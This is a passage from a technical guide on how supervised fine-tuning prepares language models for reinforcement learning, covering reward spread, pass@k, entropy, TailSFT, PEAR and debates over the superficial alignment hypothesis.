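Five malformed responses scattered through a batch would probably do little harm, because PPO can learn to avoid them if they score badly, but five from the same kind of prompt would be a serious problem. When OpenAI classified about 48,000 prompts by use, only 971, or 2%, asked the model to extract information from a text. At that share, about 5,200 PPO episodes would involve extraction, and 2,560 failures would be almost half of them.

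A random sample of 300 prompts would contain about six extraction prompts and 136 requests to generate text. If a fifth of extraction responses were malformed, the sample would contain none of those failures about 30% of the time. Developers should therefore stratify the prompts by sampling separately from each important group. Taking 300 from each of OpenAI's ten categories would need 3,000 responses and could give a 1% bound on each category's failure rate. Developers could estimate the overall failure rate by weighting each category by its share of the real prompts. Long prompts, other languages, system messages and conversations with several turns may need their own groups.

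The prompts should come from the next stage's data rather than the SFT validation set, because a checkpoint could handle one set well and fail on the other. InstructGPT's SFT training prompts had a median length of 283 tokens, compared with 62 for the PPO prompts.

### What a well-formed response leaves open

A base model can produce well-formed responses without SFT, so good format after SFT doesn't prove that SFT achieved much. The base model in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* produced them most of the time when given a carefully designed prompt. Running the same format check on the base model shows how much of the result came from SFT.

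A well-formatted answer can still be wrong. InstructGPT answered the question about eating socks with a tidy paragraph that accepted the premise and offered several theories. A model can also make factual errors in fluent prose, or give the same well-formed response every time, which leaves little variety for later training.

In OpenAI's toxicity study, a supervised model did well on a narrow measure and badly overall. Three 175-billion-parameter models continued 1,729 sentence openings, some of them rude or violent. Labellers rated each continuation for toxicity and for how naturally it followed the opening, then ranked the outputs. The SFT baseline's continuations were the least toxic, but they followed the openings least naturally and labellers liked them least.

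OpenAI suggested that the model might have produced very short or degenerate responses. This remains a guess because OpenAI did not report their lengths, but a short response can easily pass tests for toxicity, language and a correct ending. The task was also unlike most of the model's training data. Labellers ranked the same kind of supervised model above GPT-3 on customers' instructions. A format check on familiar prompts would not have revealed the difference.

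Human raters can also mistake good style for ability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT. Imitation improved their style, persona and adherence to instructions much more than their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble telling the imitations from ChatGPT despite clear differences in ability.

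Later work on mathematics suggests that imitation can improve problem solving when the demonstrations contain enough worked reasoning. Zeng and colleagues saw a large initial gain in accuracy after fine-tuning a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 15,000 worked solutions. This fits the strong results Ding and colleagues obtained from SFT alone. Both teams could measure the improvement because they checked the answers. To do the same for a general assistant, developers need some prompts with known answers, and raters with the time and expertise to check the rest.

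## Whether reinforcement learning can still improve the checkpoint

A checkpoint can write well-formed and mostly correct responses and still be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. The algorithm learns by comparing rewards, so the policy's samples have to differ in reward, and some have to be better than what it usually writes. Researchers have tried to check this before reinforcement learning using pass@k, entropy and the spread of rewards. Most of their experiments use GRPO on mathematics, puzzles or code, where a program can check the answer, and few use a learned reward model.

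### Learning from differences in reward

For a prompt $x$, let $V(x)$ be the policy's expected reward. PPO and GRPO try to raise it by following estimates of its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases it fastest:

$$\nabla V(x)=E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=E_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-V(x))\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The two forms are equal because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. The average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is therefore zero, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the average gradient. If every response the policy is likely to write gets the same reward, high or low, $r-V$ is zero for each of them and the gradient disappears.

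Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound that also covers rewards that are nearly equal:

$$\|\nabla V(x)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\text{STD}(x)^{2/3}$$

$L$ is the length of the response, $\gamma$ measures how much the model's token scores change when its weights change, and $\text{STD}(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's responses to the prompt. If the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the bound shrinks by a factor of 100. The same bound applies to PPO at the start of each iteration, when its gradient equals $\nabla V$. A KL penalty doesn't help at the start of training either, because the policy and the reference model are still identical.

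SFT avoids the problem because the demonstration supplies the good response, so the policy does not have to find it. The SFT gradient can be large even when the policy gives that response almost no probability.

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. In three datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no spread. The pretrained models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all their outputs failed in the same way. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and how much its reward later changed was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under SFT.

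A policy might also fail on such prompts because it samples too few responses to estimate the gradient well. To rule this out, the researchers built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still made little progress on inputs with a small spread, while SFT quickly reached the maximum reward.

On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached a training reward of 0.101, while PPO after SFT reached 0.537. Trying to make the policy more random with higher temperatures, larger learning rates or entropy bonuses did not improve the result of PPO alone. With SFT on only 1% of the labelled inputs and for 40% of the usual training steps, the final reward was still 96% of what a full SFT stage gave. This suggests that a short SFT stage can be enough to give reinforcement learning a signal, at least for small models on narrow tasks. A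 general assistant may need more SFT because it has to cover many more kinds of prompt.

### Groups with no signal

When a reward is simply right or wrong, the spread depends only on the success rate. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that all $g$ responses in a GRPO group get the same reward is

$$(1-p)^g+p^g$$

| Success rate on the prompt | No signal in a group of 8 | No signal in a group of 64 |
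|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | almost 0% |
| 0.2 | 16.8% | almost 0% |
| 0.083 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 27% |
| 0.002 | 98% | 88% |
| 0.98 | 85% | 27% |

Larger groups help with hard problems, but generating eight times as many samples takes about eight times as much computation. The last row shows that problems the policy nearly always solves waste as many groups as very hard ones.

These figures are for a single prompt, and an average success rate over prompts can be misleading. If a checkpoint always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 0.5, but none of its groups contains any signal. A team should therefore calculate the share for each prompt, then average the shares. The result depends on the prompts as well as the checkpoint, so changing the prompts can sometimes fix a bad result.

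Groups with no correct response are the more serious part of the problem. When $k$ equals the group size, $1-\text{pass@}k$ is the share of such groups.

### Predicting the result from pass@k and validation loss

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested such predictors by training hundreds of models with SFT followed by GRPO, using more than a million GPU hours. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, they used mathematics solutions written by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1 for SFT and the training problems of the MATH benchmark for GRPO. For Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, they used the AceReasoner1.1 solutions and the DeepScaleR problems. The Llama and Mistral models had already been post-trained, so this was an additional round of SFT for them.

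Each GRPO run lasted three epochs and took up to five days. The researchers measured average accuracy on seven benchmarks: MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC, Olympiad, Minerva, AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, and AIME 2025. They ran GRPO at least four times for each recipe, evaluated several checkpoints and kept the best score. The reported scores therefore show what GRPO can reach from a checkpoint with some luck and selection, and a single run could be less predictable.

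The table gives rank correlations between the predicted and actual results after GRPO. A value of 1 means the predictor ranked all the checkpoints in the right order.

| Predictor | Llama, same data source, different amounts and epochs | Mistral, same data source, different amounts and epochs | Llama, different datasets | Mistral, different datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after SFT | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
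| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | not comparable | not comparable |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Accuracy after SFT was still informative, but selecting by it often missed the best candidate. Pass@64 ranked the checkpoints well in all four comparisons. Predicting the actual score was harder than ranking. When the researchers fitted a line to half of the Mistral checkpoints and used it to predict the rest, pass@64 explained 57% of the variance on average and validation loss explained 79%, both with large uncertainty.

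#### The direction of the loss relation

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, validation loss rose as the model repeated the same examples, and checkpoints with a higher loss gained less from GRPO. The correlation of 0.94 is positive because it compares actual results with results predicted from the loss, and accurate predictions correlate positively with results whether a higher loss is better or worse. A sentence in the paper's introduction can be read as saying that checkpoints with a higher loss gain more.

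A checkpoint with a slightly higher loss can still perform better after reinforcement learning if it is already much more accurate. The researchers therefore recommend discarding a checkpoint only when it has both lower accuracy and higher loss than the alternatives.

They did not use loss to compare SFT datasets because each dataset had its own validation examples, whereas Ding and colleagues used a shared set of held-out solutions.

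#### Repeated and short examples

In most experiments, two epochs of SFT on half of the examples gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after GRPO. Further repetition improved accuracy after SFT but not after GRPO. The Mistral model's accuracy after SFT kept improving for up to four epochs, but its accuracy after GRPO stopped improving after two. In another comparison, eight epochs took four times the compute of two epochs on the same data and gave better accuracy after SFT, but a visibly worse result after GRPO.

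Short solutions had a similar effect. With the same SFT budget, models trained on the shortest examples improved faster at first but often ended up worse than models trained on solutions of varying lengths. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions are easy to imitate because they resemble what the model already writes, but teach less of the reasoning that GRPO could build on. A team that selects data by accuracy after SFT would tend to choose these short examples.

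#### The Qwen3 exception

For Qwen3-4B-Base, SFT raised accuracy substantially, but more SFT data left accuracy after GRPO about the same, and repeating the data for more epochs lowered it. The researchers left Qwen3 out of their correlations because the final scores were too close together. There is therefore good evidence for using their predictors to choose among SFT checkpoints, but less for using them to decide whether to do SFT at all. A team should include the untouched base model among its candidates.

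The exception seems to depend on the task as well as the model. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same base model on automatically checked logic puzzles. After GRPO, the model solved 49.5% of the puzzles if it had first been through SFT, compared with 8.0% if it had not. The results likely differ between the tasks because Qwen3's pretraining had already covered much of the mathematics but not the puzzles.

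#### How to measure pass@k

Drawing exactly $k$ responses per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. The usual method draws a larger number $n$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and calculates

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses chosen from the $n$ contain no correct one. Suppose 4 of 256 responses to a problem are correct. That problem's pass@1 is only 0.016, but its pass@64 is 0.69. Pass@64 can therefore reveal differences between checkpoints with the same accuracy.

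A very large $k$ can also count successes that will seldom occur in training. At a success rate of 0.01, pass@64 is 47%, but a group of eight responses contains a correct one only 7.7% of the time. Training for several epochs gives the policy more attempts at each problem, so the right $k$ lies somewhere between the group size and the total number of attempts per problem.

Pass@k has been less reliable when the checkpoints come from different training objectives. Zhang and colleagues compared 19 models on logic puzzles and found that pass@k at large $k$ did not always rank them correctly. Accuracy misranked them more severely. The Qwen3-1.7B checkpoint with the highest accuracy before reinforcement learning ranked last after GRPO. Its objective trains only on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

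### Entropy as an early warning

Entropy is easier to measure than pass@k because it needs no answer checker. SFT usually reduces entropy, and *Light-IF* (2025), which trains models to follow complex instructions, reports a reduction even on samples outside the SFT data. If a policy generates nearly the same response every time, the rewards will be nearly the same too.

In *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* (2026), Li, Huzhang and colleagues found that in mathematics, the most accurate SFT checkpoint often gave a worse result after reinforcement learning than the most diverse one. They measured diversity with entropy and self-BLEU (the overlap in wording between a model's responses). They think that SFT can move a model too far from the base model's distribution before the usual signs of overfitting appear, and they recommend stopping SFT when diversity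 peaks.

#### A test on two code models

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, proposed a numerical entropy limit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 5,000 programming problems and saved checkpoints at different points in training. They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps, using groups of eight, no KL penalty, and a reward that depended on passing all the unit tests. They evaluated the results on 40 problems from HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming tasks. The table gives averages over three runs for the Qwen model.

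| SFT epochs | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO (20 samples) | Pass@10 before GRPO (128 samples) | Pass@10 after GRPO (128 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 | 0.553 |

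The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 had the lowest peak score. The rank correlation with peak score was −0.75 for pass@1 and +0.69 for entropy. This reversal did not occur with the DeepSeek model, whose peak scores were between 0.861 and 0.891. All four of its checkpoints improved slightly with GRPO.

The measurements with 128 samples weaken the Qwen result considerably. The difference between the shallowest and deepest checkpoints shrinks from 0.325 to 0.044, and GRPO lowers every checkpoint's pass@10. The best score after GRPO, 0.643, is below the 0.700 that the deepest checkpoint had before GRPO. The number of samples can't explain the discrepancy between the two sets of measurements, because the pass@10 estimator has the same expected value with 20 samples as with 128. The experiment mainly shows that this GRPO recipe damaged the Qwen model, and did more damage after longer SFT.

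Pass@64 had a weaker correlation of +0.57 here, but this was a poor test of the metric because the scores ranged only from 0.897 to 0.932, a difference of about one and a half problems out of 40. Comparing checkpoints by pass@k requires problems hard enough for the checkpoints' scores to differ clearly.

#### The two thresholds

Aphale and Liu define a critical success rate, below which most groups have no signal. For groups of eight, it is the solution below 0.5 of

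$$(1-p)^8+p^8=\tfrac12$$

This gives 0.083. The approximation $1-0.5^{1/8}$, which ignores the negligible term $p^8$, gives the same number to three decimal places.

None of the Qwen checkpoints started below 0.083, so the threshold would not have rejected any of them. In one run, the deepest checkpoint fell to a success rate of 0.020 after 200 steps. At that rate, according to the formula, 85% of groups provide no signal. This lack of signal explains why the checkpoint had trouble recovering, but not why it declined. Before GRPO, the deepest checkpoint had the largest reward variance according to the formula, and variance was negatively correlated with the final result.

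The calculation also uses an average success rate, which can understate the share of groups without signal. For the deepest DeepSeek checkpoint, the average of 0.413 gives a share of 1.5%. But the checkpoint's pass@10 was 0.854, so ten attempts contained no correct program 14.6% of the time. At least 14.6% of groups of eight would therefore have had no signal on the problems tested, about ten times the calculated share.

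The entropy limit is separate from this threshold. Aphale and Liu set it at 0.18 nats after looking at the Qwen results, and they do not expect the exact value to apply to other models. In the run they used to set it, the limit flagged the checkpoints at 1.9, 2.9 and 5.8 epochs. In the measurements with 128 samples, the checkpoint at 1.9 epochs had the best score after GRPO, while the unflagged checkpoint at 3.8 epochs had the second-worst.

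These errors may be partly due to the researchers measuring entropy only at the first token of the response. All the checkpoints had learned to open with a block of reasoning, so unless the prompt already contained the opening marker, this measurement could mostly reflect how reliably a model wrote that marker. Averaging entropy over whole sampled responses would better measure how much they vary.

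Entropy was more useful once training had started. Its value at step 10 of GRPO correlated at +0.82 with the peak score. Aphale and Liu suggest stopping a run if entropy has fallen by more than half between steps 10 and 150, which would save 62.5% of the planned steps.

#### High entropy from noise

A model can have high entropy because it has many good ways to continue, but also because it gives some probability to nonsense. A model that splits its probability evenly between two good tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats. One that gives 0.9 to a single good token and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over 100,000 unsuitable ones has an entropy of about 1.48 nats, more than twice as high, even though it has only one useful option.

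Aphale and Liu tried to restore the deepest Qwen checkpoint's entropy with label smoothing, which trains a model to give a little probability to every token in its vocabulary. Entropy rose, but the peak pass@10 during GRPO was only 0.214, the worst in the study. They attribute this to noise of the kind just described. That explanation is doubtful, because the smoothed model had a pass@1 of 0.600 before GRPO, compared with 0.187 for the ordinary checkpoint, and a model that sampled many random tokens could hardly write working programs 60% of the time. A lack of reward spread does not explain the failure well either, since by the formula fewer than 2% of the smoothed model's groups would have had no signal.

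Low entropy is also harmless where the model should be certain, such as when it closes a bracket or copies a name from the prompt. Entropy is therefore better for comparing neighbouring checkpoints from one SFT run than for accepting or rejecting a single checkpoint. A team that can check answers should confirm its choice with pass@k.

### Changing supervised fine-tuning to keep coverage

Stopping SFT early limits the loss of coverage, but the model also stops learning examples it has not yet mastered. Several groups have instead changed the SFT objective so that training can continue with less loss of coverage.

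#### Skipping examples the model has learned

Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of a demonstration even when the model already produces it easily. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, stop training on such examples. They use a formal measure of coverage,

$$\text{Cov}_N=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

where $\pi_D$ is the source of the demonstrations and $\pi$ is the model. With $N=16$, this is the share of the source's responses that are at least 16 times less probable under the model than under the source, so a lower value is better. Raising a response from half to all of its probability under the source does not change the measure, but rescuing a neglected response does.

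The source's probabilities are usually unknown, so TailSFT uses the model's own progress. It records the loss on every example before training. At each step, it leaves out of the update a set fraction of the batch, choosing the examples whose loss has fallen most since then. The rest of the training procedure is unchanged.

The researchers fine-tuned the Olmo 3 7B base model on one mathematics dataset and three code datasets. TailSFT gave a higher pass@16 than standard SFT in 15 of 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark, by up to 16.8 percentage points. Its effect on pass@1 was mixed. The researchers then ran the same GRPO procedure from both kinds of checkpoint, with four responses per prompt.

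| SFT data | Benchmark | Pass@1 before GRPO: standard / TailSFT | Pass@1 after GRPO: standard / TailSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | MATH-500, hardest level | 24.8% / 25.2% | 57.7% / 60.3% |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7% / 4.0% | 14.4% / 15.6% |
| BigCode | MBPP+ | 53.0% / 51.4% | 69.6% / 73.5% |
| Magicoder | MBPP+ | 55.4% / 54.6% | 70.5% / 73.2% |
| OpenCodeInstruct | MBPP+ | 58.3% / 55.8% | 74.7% / 76.3% |

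In all three code comparisons, the TailSFT checkpoint was less accurate before GRPO and more accurate after it. Since the model, data and GRPO procedure were the same within each pair, this is good evidence that choosing by pass@1 can select the wrong checkpoint. The evidence about pass@16 is less conclusive, because TailSFT's pass@16 advantage before GRPO in the last row was only 1.2 points, about the size of the variation between evaluations. The gains after GRPO are also modest, between 1.2 and 3.9 points.

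Malladi and colleagues also offer a way to tell whether ordinary SFT has reduced a model's coverage. They take problems that the base model sometimes solves within 16 attempts, convert each success rate $p$ into $1-(1-p)^{16}$, and add up the losses and gains after SFT separately. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems with probability 0.10, and SFT changes these probabilities to 0.02 and 0.60. Average accuracy rises from 0.10 to 0.31. But the chance of solving the first problem at least once in 16 attempts falls by 0.54, while the chance for the second rises by only 0.19, so the ratio of loss to gain is 2.9.

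The ratio was above 1 in 11 of the 18 combinations. TailSFT improved pass@16 on the selected problems in 10 of these and left it essentially unchanged in the other. It also helped in several cases with a ratio below 1, so a ratio below 1 does not show that standard SFT was the better choice.

#### Weighting tokens by what follows them

Zhang and colleagues start from the difference between the text in demonstrations and the text that a policy writes for itself. A demonstrator may follow a step with a clever argument that the policy would almost never produce. Training the policy to take that step could then lead it into situations where it doesn't know how to continue. Their method, PEAR, multiplies the loss on token $t$ by the weight

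$$G_t=\lambda^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

$T$ is the length of the response, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the demonstrations. The discount $\lambda$ is 0.999. If $\pi_\theta$ gives each of the next 100 tokens 98% of the probability that $\pi_\beta$ gave it, the weight is about 0.12. The final token always has a weight of 1. Products of many ratios can become extreme, so the researchers limit both the individual ratios and the resulting weight.

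The paper compared PEAR with standard SFT by fine-tuning four models on mathematics solutions by Qwen3-8B and then applying GRPO. For three of the models, average accuracy on five benchmarks was between 4 and 6 points higher with PEAR. For the fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it was 39% with PEAR and 14% with standard SFT. The paper's most prominent result, an increase in pass@8 on AIME 2025 from 5% to 35%, also comes from this model. Its standard SFT baseline was unusually weak, solving 36% of MATH-500 after GRPO, compared with 63% for another Qwen model of the same size. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from avoiding damage that standard SFT had done, and the gains of 4 to 6 points are a better guide to what other teams can expect.

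Looking ahead seems essential to the method. Weighting each token only by its own probability ratio lowered the average result for Qwen3-8B-Base from 36% to 30%, while PEAR raised it to 41%. PEAR needs token probabilities from the demonstrator, which human writers and many commercial models don't provide. In tests on puzzles, probabilities from a different Qwen3 model were an adequate substitute.

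PEAR and TailSFT partly conflict. TailSFT concentrates on examples that the model has made least progress on, while PEAR gives little weight to tokens whose continuations have low probability under the model. Neither team tested the other's method, so it is unclear which one a given dataset needs. It may be better to train more on demonstrations that are rare but within the model's ability, and less on those it could never complete alone.

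#### Other ways to limit narrowing

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) limits how far SFT moves the policy, much as PPO limits its own updates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained this way had higher entropy throughout later reinforcement learning on mathematics, and better final results, than with standard SFT. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, however, PEAR beat proximal SFT on both mathematics and puzzles.

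*Light-IF* trains on only some of the tokens at each step, choosing them by entropy and loss. Li and colleagues adjust the loss for individual tokens and longer passages so that the model learns new patterns while staying closer to the base model. They report better final results than from stopping at peak diversity. *Behavior Injection* changes the demonstrations instead of the loss, adding examples of exploring alternatives and of building on what has worked. According to its analysis, whether reinforcement learning works also depends partly on the success rate of the policy's own samples.

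### Reward spread with a learned reward model

A learned reward model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score, so counting groups with identical rewards is no longer useful. The corresponding measurement is the spread of scores across responses to one prompt. The total variance of the scores has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(r)=E_x\big[\text{Var}(r\mid x)\big]+\text{Var}_x\big(E[r\mid x]\big)$$

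The policy can learn which response to prefer only from the first part, the variation within each prompt. The second part arises because some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the response. A histogram of all the scores mixes the two, so it can show a wide spread even when the responses to each prompt are almost identical.

A wide spread of scores within each prompt does not guarantee much room for improvement either. Suppose that 90% of checkpoint A's responses score 1, and the other 10% are garbled and score −4. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. For checkpoint B, 90% of responses score 0 and 10% score 2, so the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is only 0.6. Reinforcing the best responses could raise B's mean to 2, but can only raise A's to 1, by removing the garbled responses. The average score of the best response in 16 shows this difference. It is 1.0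 for A and 1.6 for B, and is used in much the same way as pass@16.

Some of the spread will also be error in the reward model. GRPO makes this worse when it divides by the group's standard deviation, because a difference of 0.01 between two equally good answers then counts as much as a difference of several points. Choosing the highest of 16 scores also favours responses that the reward model overrates.

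Razin and colleagues' theorem applies to PPO with any bounded reward, including a learned one, so a checkpoint whose responses all score about the same should learn slowly in RLHF too. With a KL penalty, the best policy still depends on the checkpoint's original probabilities. Razin and colleagues used PPO in their experiments, but none of the rewards came from human feedback.

The evidence for pass@k, entropy and the modified SFT objectives comes from settings less like the classic pipeline. Kang and colleagues studied only GRPO on mathematics, and Malladi and colleagues and Aphale and Liu used right-or-wrong rewards. Zhang and colleagues report that PEAR also helped with instruction-following, but most of their experiments used automatic checks. None of these results shows that the checkpoint with the widest spread of reward-model scores, or the highest entropy, leads to the policy that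 people prefer after PPO.

A team using a learned reward model can test whether reinforcement learning is likely to help by sampling 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and asking people to compare the highest-scoring response with a random one. If people usually prefer the highest-scoring response, the checkpoint already produces some answers that are better than its average, and the reward model scores them highly. If they have no preference, more PPO training would mostly reinforce the reward model's mistakes.

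## Shaping behaviour and acquiring knowledge

When a supervised checkpoint answers a question wrongly, it may be able to produce the right answer but rarely do so, or it may never have learned the answer. Reinforcement learning can help only in the first case. Accounts of SFT don't always distinguish these cases. Jiang and colleagues, for example, describe its role in RLHF as injecting general knowledge. Nearly all the research on this difference tests models directly after SFT, without a reward model or PPO.

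### Telling the two apart

If SFT has only changed which of its available responses a model gives, a carefully written prompt should often get a similar response from the base model. The prompt can describe the task and include examples, but must not supply the fact being tested. SFT has added knowledge if the model can answer reworded questions about a fact and draw consequences from it, and no prompt could get the base model to do so.

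A team cannot fully verify that no prompt works. If a base model gives the right answer with probability 0.01, 16 samples will all miss it about 85% of the time. A model may also store a fact that it fails to recall. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, suggest that fine-tuning can sometimes impair a model's recall of a fact without erasing the fact.

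Many training goals involve both behaviour and knowledge. Suppose a company wants replies in its own JSON layout. If the base model can follow the layout after seeing a description and two examples, SFT mostly shapes behaviour. But if the company wants to omit the description from the prompt, the model also has to learn the field names. The company can test this small amount of new knowledge directly by leaving out the description and checking the format of the replies.

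Teaching a model jargon can mean shaping its behaviour or giving it new knowledge. Most models will write "myocardial infarction" instead of "heart attack" if the prompt asks for clinical language. But no prompt can extract the meaning of a hospital's private abbreviations from a model that has never seen them. After SFT, a model might use such an abbreviation in all the right places without being able to explain it, so testers should ask the model what it stands for.

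A reasoning procedure, such as splitting a problem into smaller questions, is harder to classify. A prompt can usually make a base model write in steps, but the steps may be wrong. If the base model completes the procedure in some of its samples, SFT may only be making it do so more reliably. If the base model fails in hundreds of samples and the fine-tuned model succeeds on new problems, SFT has added a skill. That skill is new to the model but is not a fact, so neither definition fits it well.

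Learning to admit ignorance depends on what a model already knows and adds no new knowledge. Any base model can write "I don't know", but it is difficult to train one to write it only for questions it can't answer. A test must also include questions that the base model can answer, because a model that refuses every question would get a perfect score on unanswerable ones.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

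*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known claim that SFT only shapes behaviour. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for alignment.

They tested this by training LIMA on 1,000 examples, three-quarters of them taken from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated its responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, the figure was 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

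This is good evidence that a strong base model needs few demonstrations to become a usable assistant. It is much weaker evidence about knowledge, because the raters compared open-ended responses and the researchers did not test whether the model had learned any facts from the demonstrations.

#### Comparing tokens before and after alignment

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had an aligned model write a response, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the response so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen.

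Llama 2 7B and its chat version, which had been through SFT and RLHF, had the same top choice of token at 77.7% of positions. The chat model's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as greetings, linking words and safety disclaimers, while words that carried facts usually ranked first in both models. Two other pairs of models, whose aligned versions had been through SFT only, gave similar results. The differences were largest near the start of a response.

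These percentages make the models look more alike than their responses would be, because the base model was always given the aligned model's text to continue. If it matched each token with an independent probability of 77.7%, it would write the same first ten tokens on its own only about 8% of the time. Changing one token near the start can also turn a refusal into an answer. The comparison shows only that the base model can continue an assistant's response that the aligned model has started.

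Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt named URIAL to test whether a base model could begin a response if given help. The prompt consists of general instructions and three example conversations, 1,011 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the model's responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

| Base model | Average score with URIAL | Average score of an aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
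| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

The prompting test indicates that most of the behaviour these aligned models acquired was already available in the base model, but Lin and colleagues say that mathematics, coding and interactive agents may still require fine-tuning.

#### Replies to the hypothesis

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that ratings of style can hide large differences in ability. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o was given the prompt used to judge LIMA and asked to compare the two copies' responses, it preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%.

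The researchers also sorted the errors of models trained on increasing amounts of data. Most of the formatting improvement came from the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. A few examples are therefore not enough for every task. The later examples did not necessarily teach new skills, because accuracy also rises when a model uses an existing skill more reliably.

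*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial only what a model can gain from a change to its final output layer. By that standard, learning to solve GSM8K problems was not superficial. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) reply that knowledge does not have to be readable from one layer to be present in the model. They propose measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task:

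$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ the required score and $\theta$ the model's weights. $P$ is a program that can use those weights, and $\text{len}(P)$ is its length in bits. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of added weights. A task is superficial for a model if a short program reaches a high score.

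With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model solved 72.2% of GSM8K problems. Without such a program, the base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. Programs of about 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and longer ones helped little. But SmolLM3, a smaller base model, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference, partly because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

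All these lengths are upper limits, since a shorter program might exist. They also leave out the computation needed to find the program.

The same measure may explain why facts differ from format. A format takes the same space to describe however many prompts a model answers, but unrelated facts take more space as their number grows. Specifying a birth year from 200 equally likely years takes about 7.6 bits, so a thousand such years take about 7,600 bits, more than the whole program that brought Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K.

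The hypothesis still stands as the claim that a strong base model needs little information to adopt an assistant's manner and use many of the abilities it already has. But SFT can teach more than style, and a few examples are not enough to reach the best performance on every task.

### Demonstrations of facts the model does not have

If a model gets most of its facts from pretraining, some demonstrations will contain facts it never learned. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that such demonstrations can teach a model to make things up. Leo Gao had raised a similar concern about imitation in 2021.

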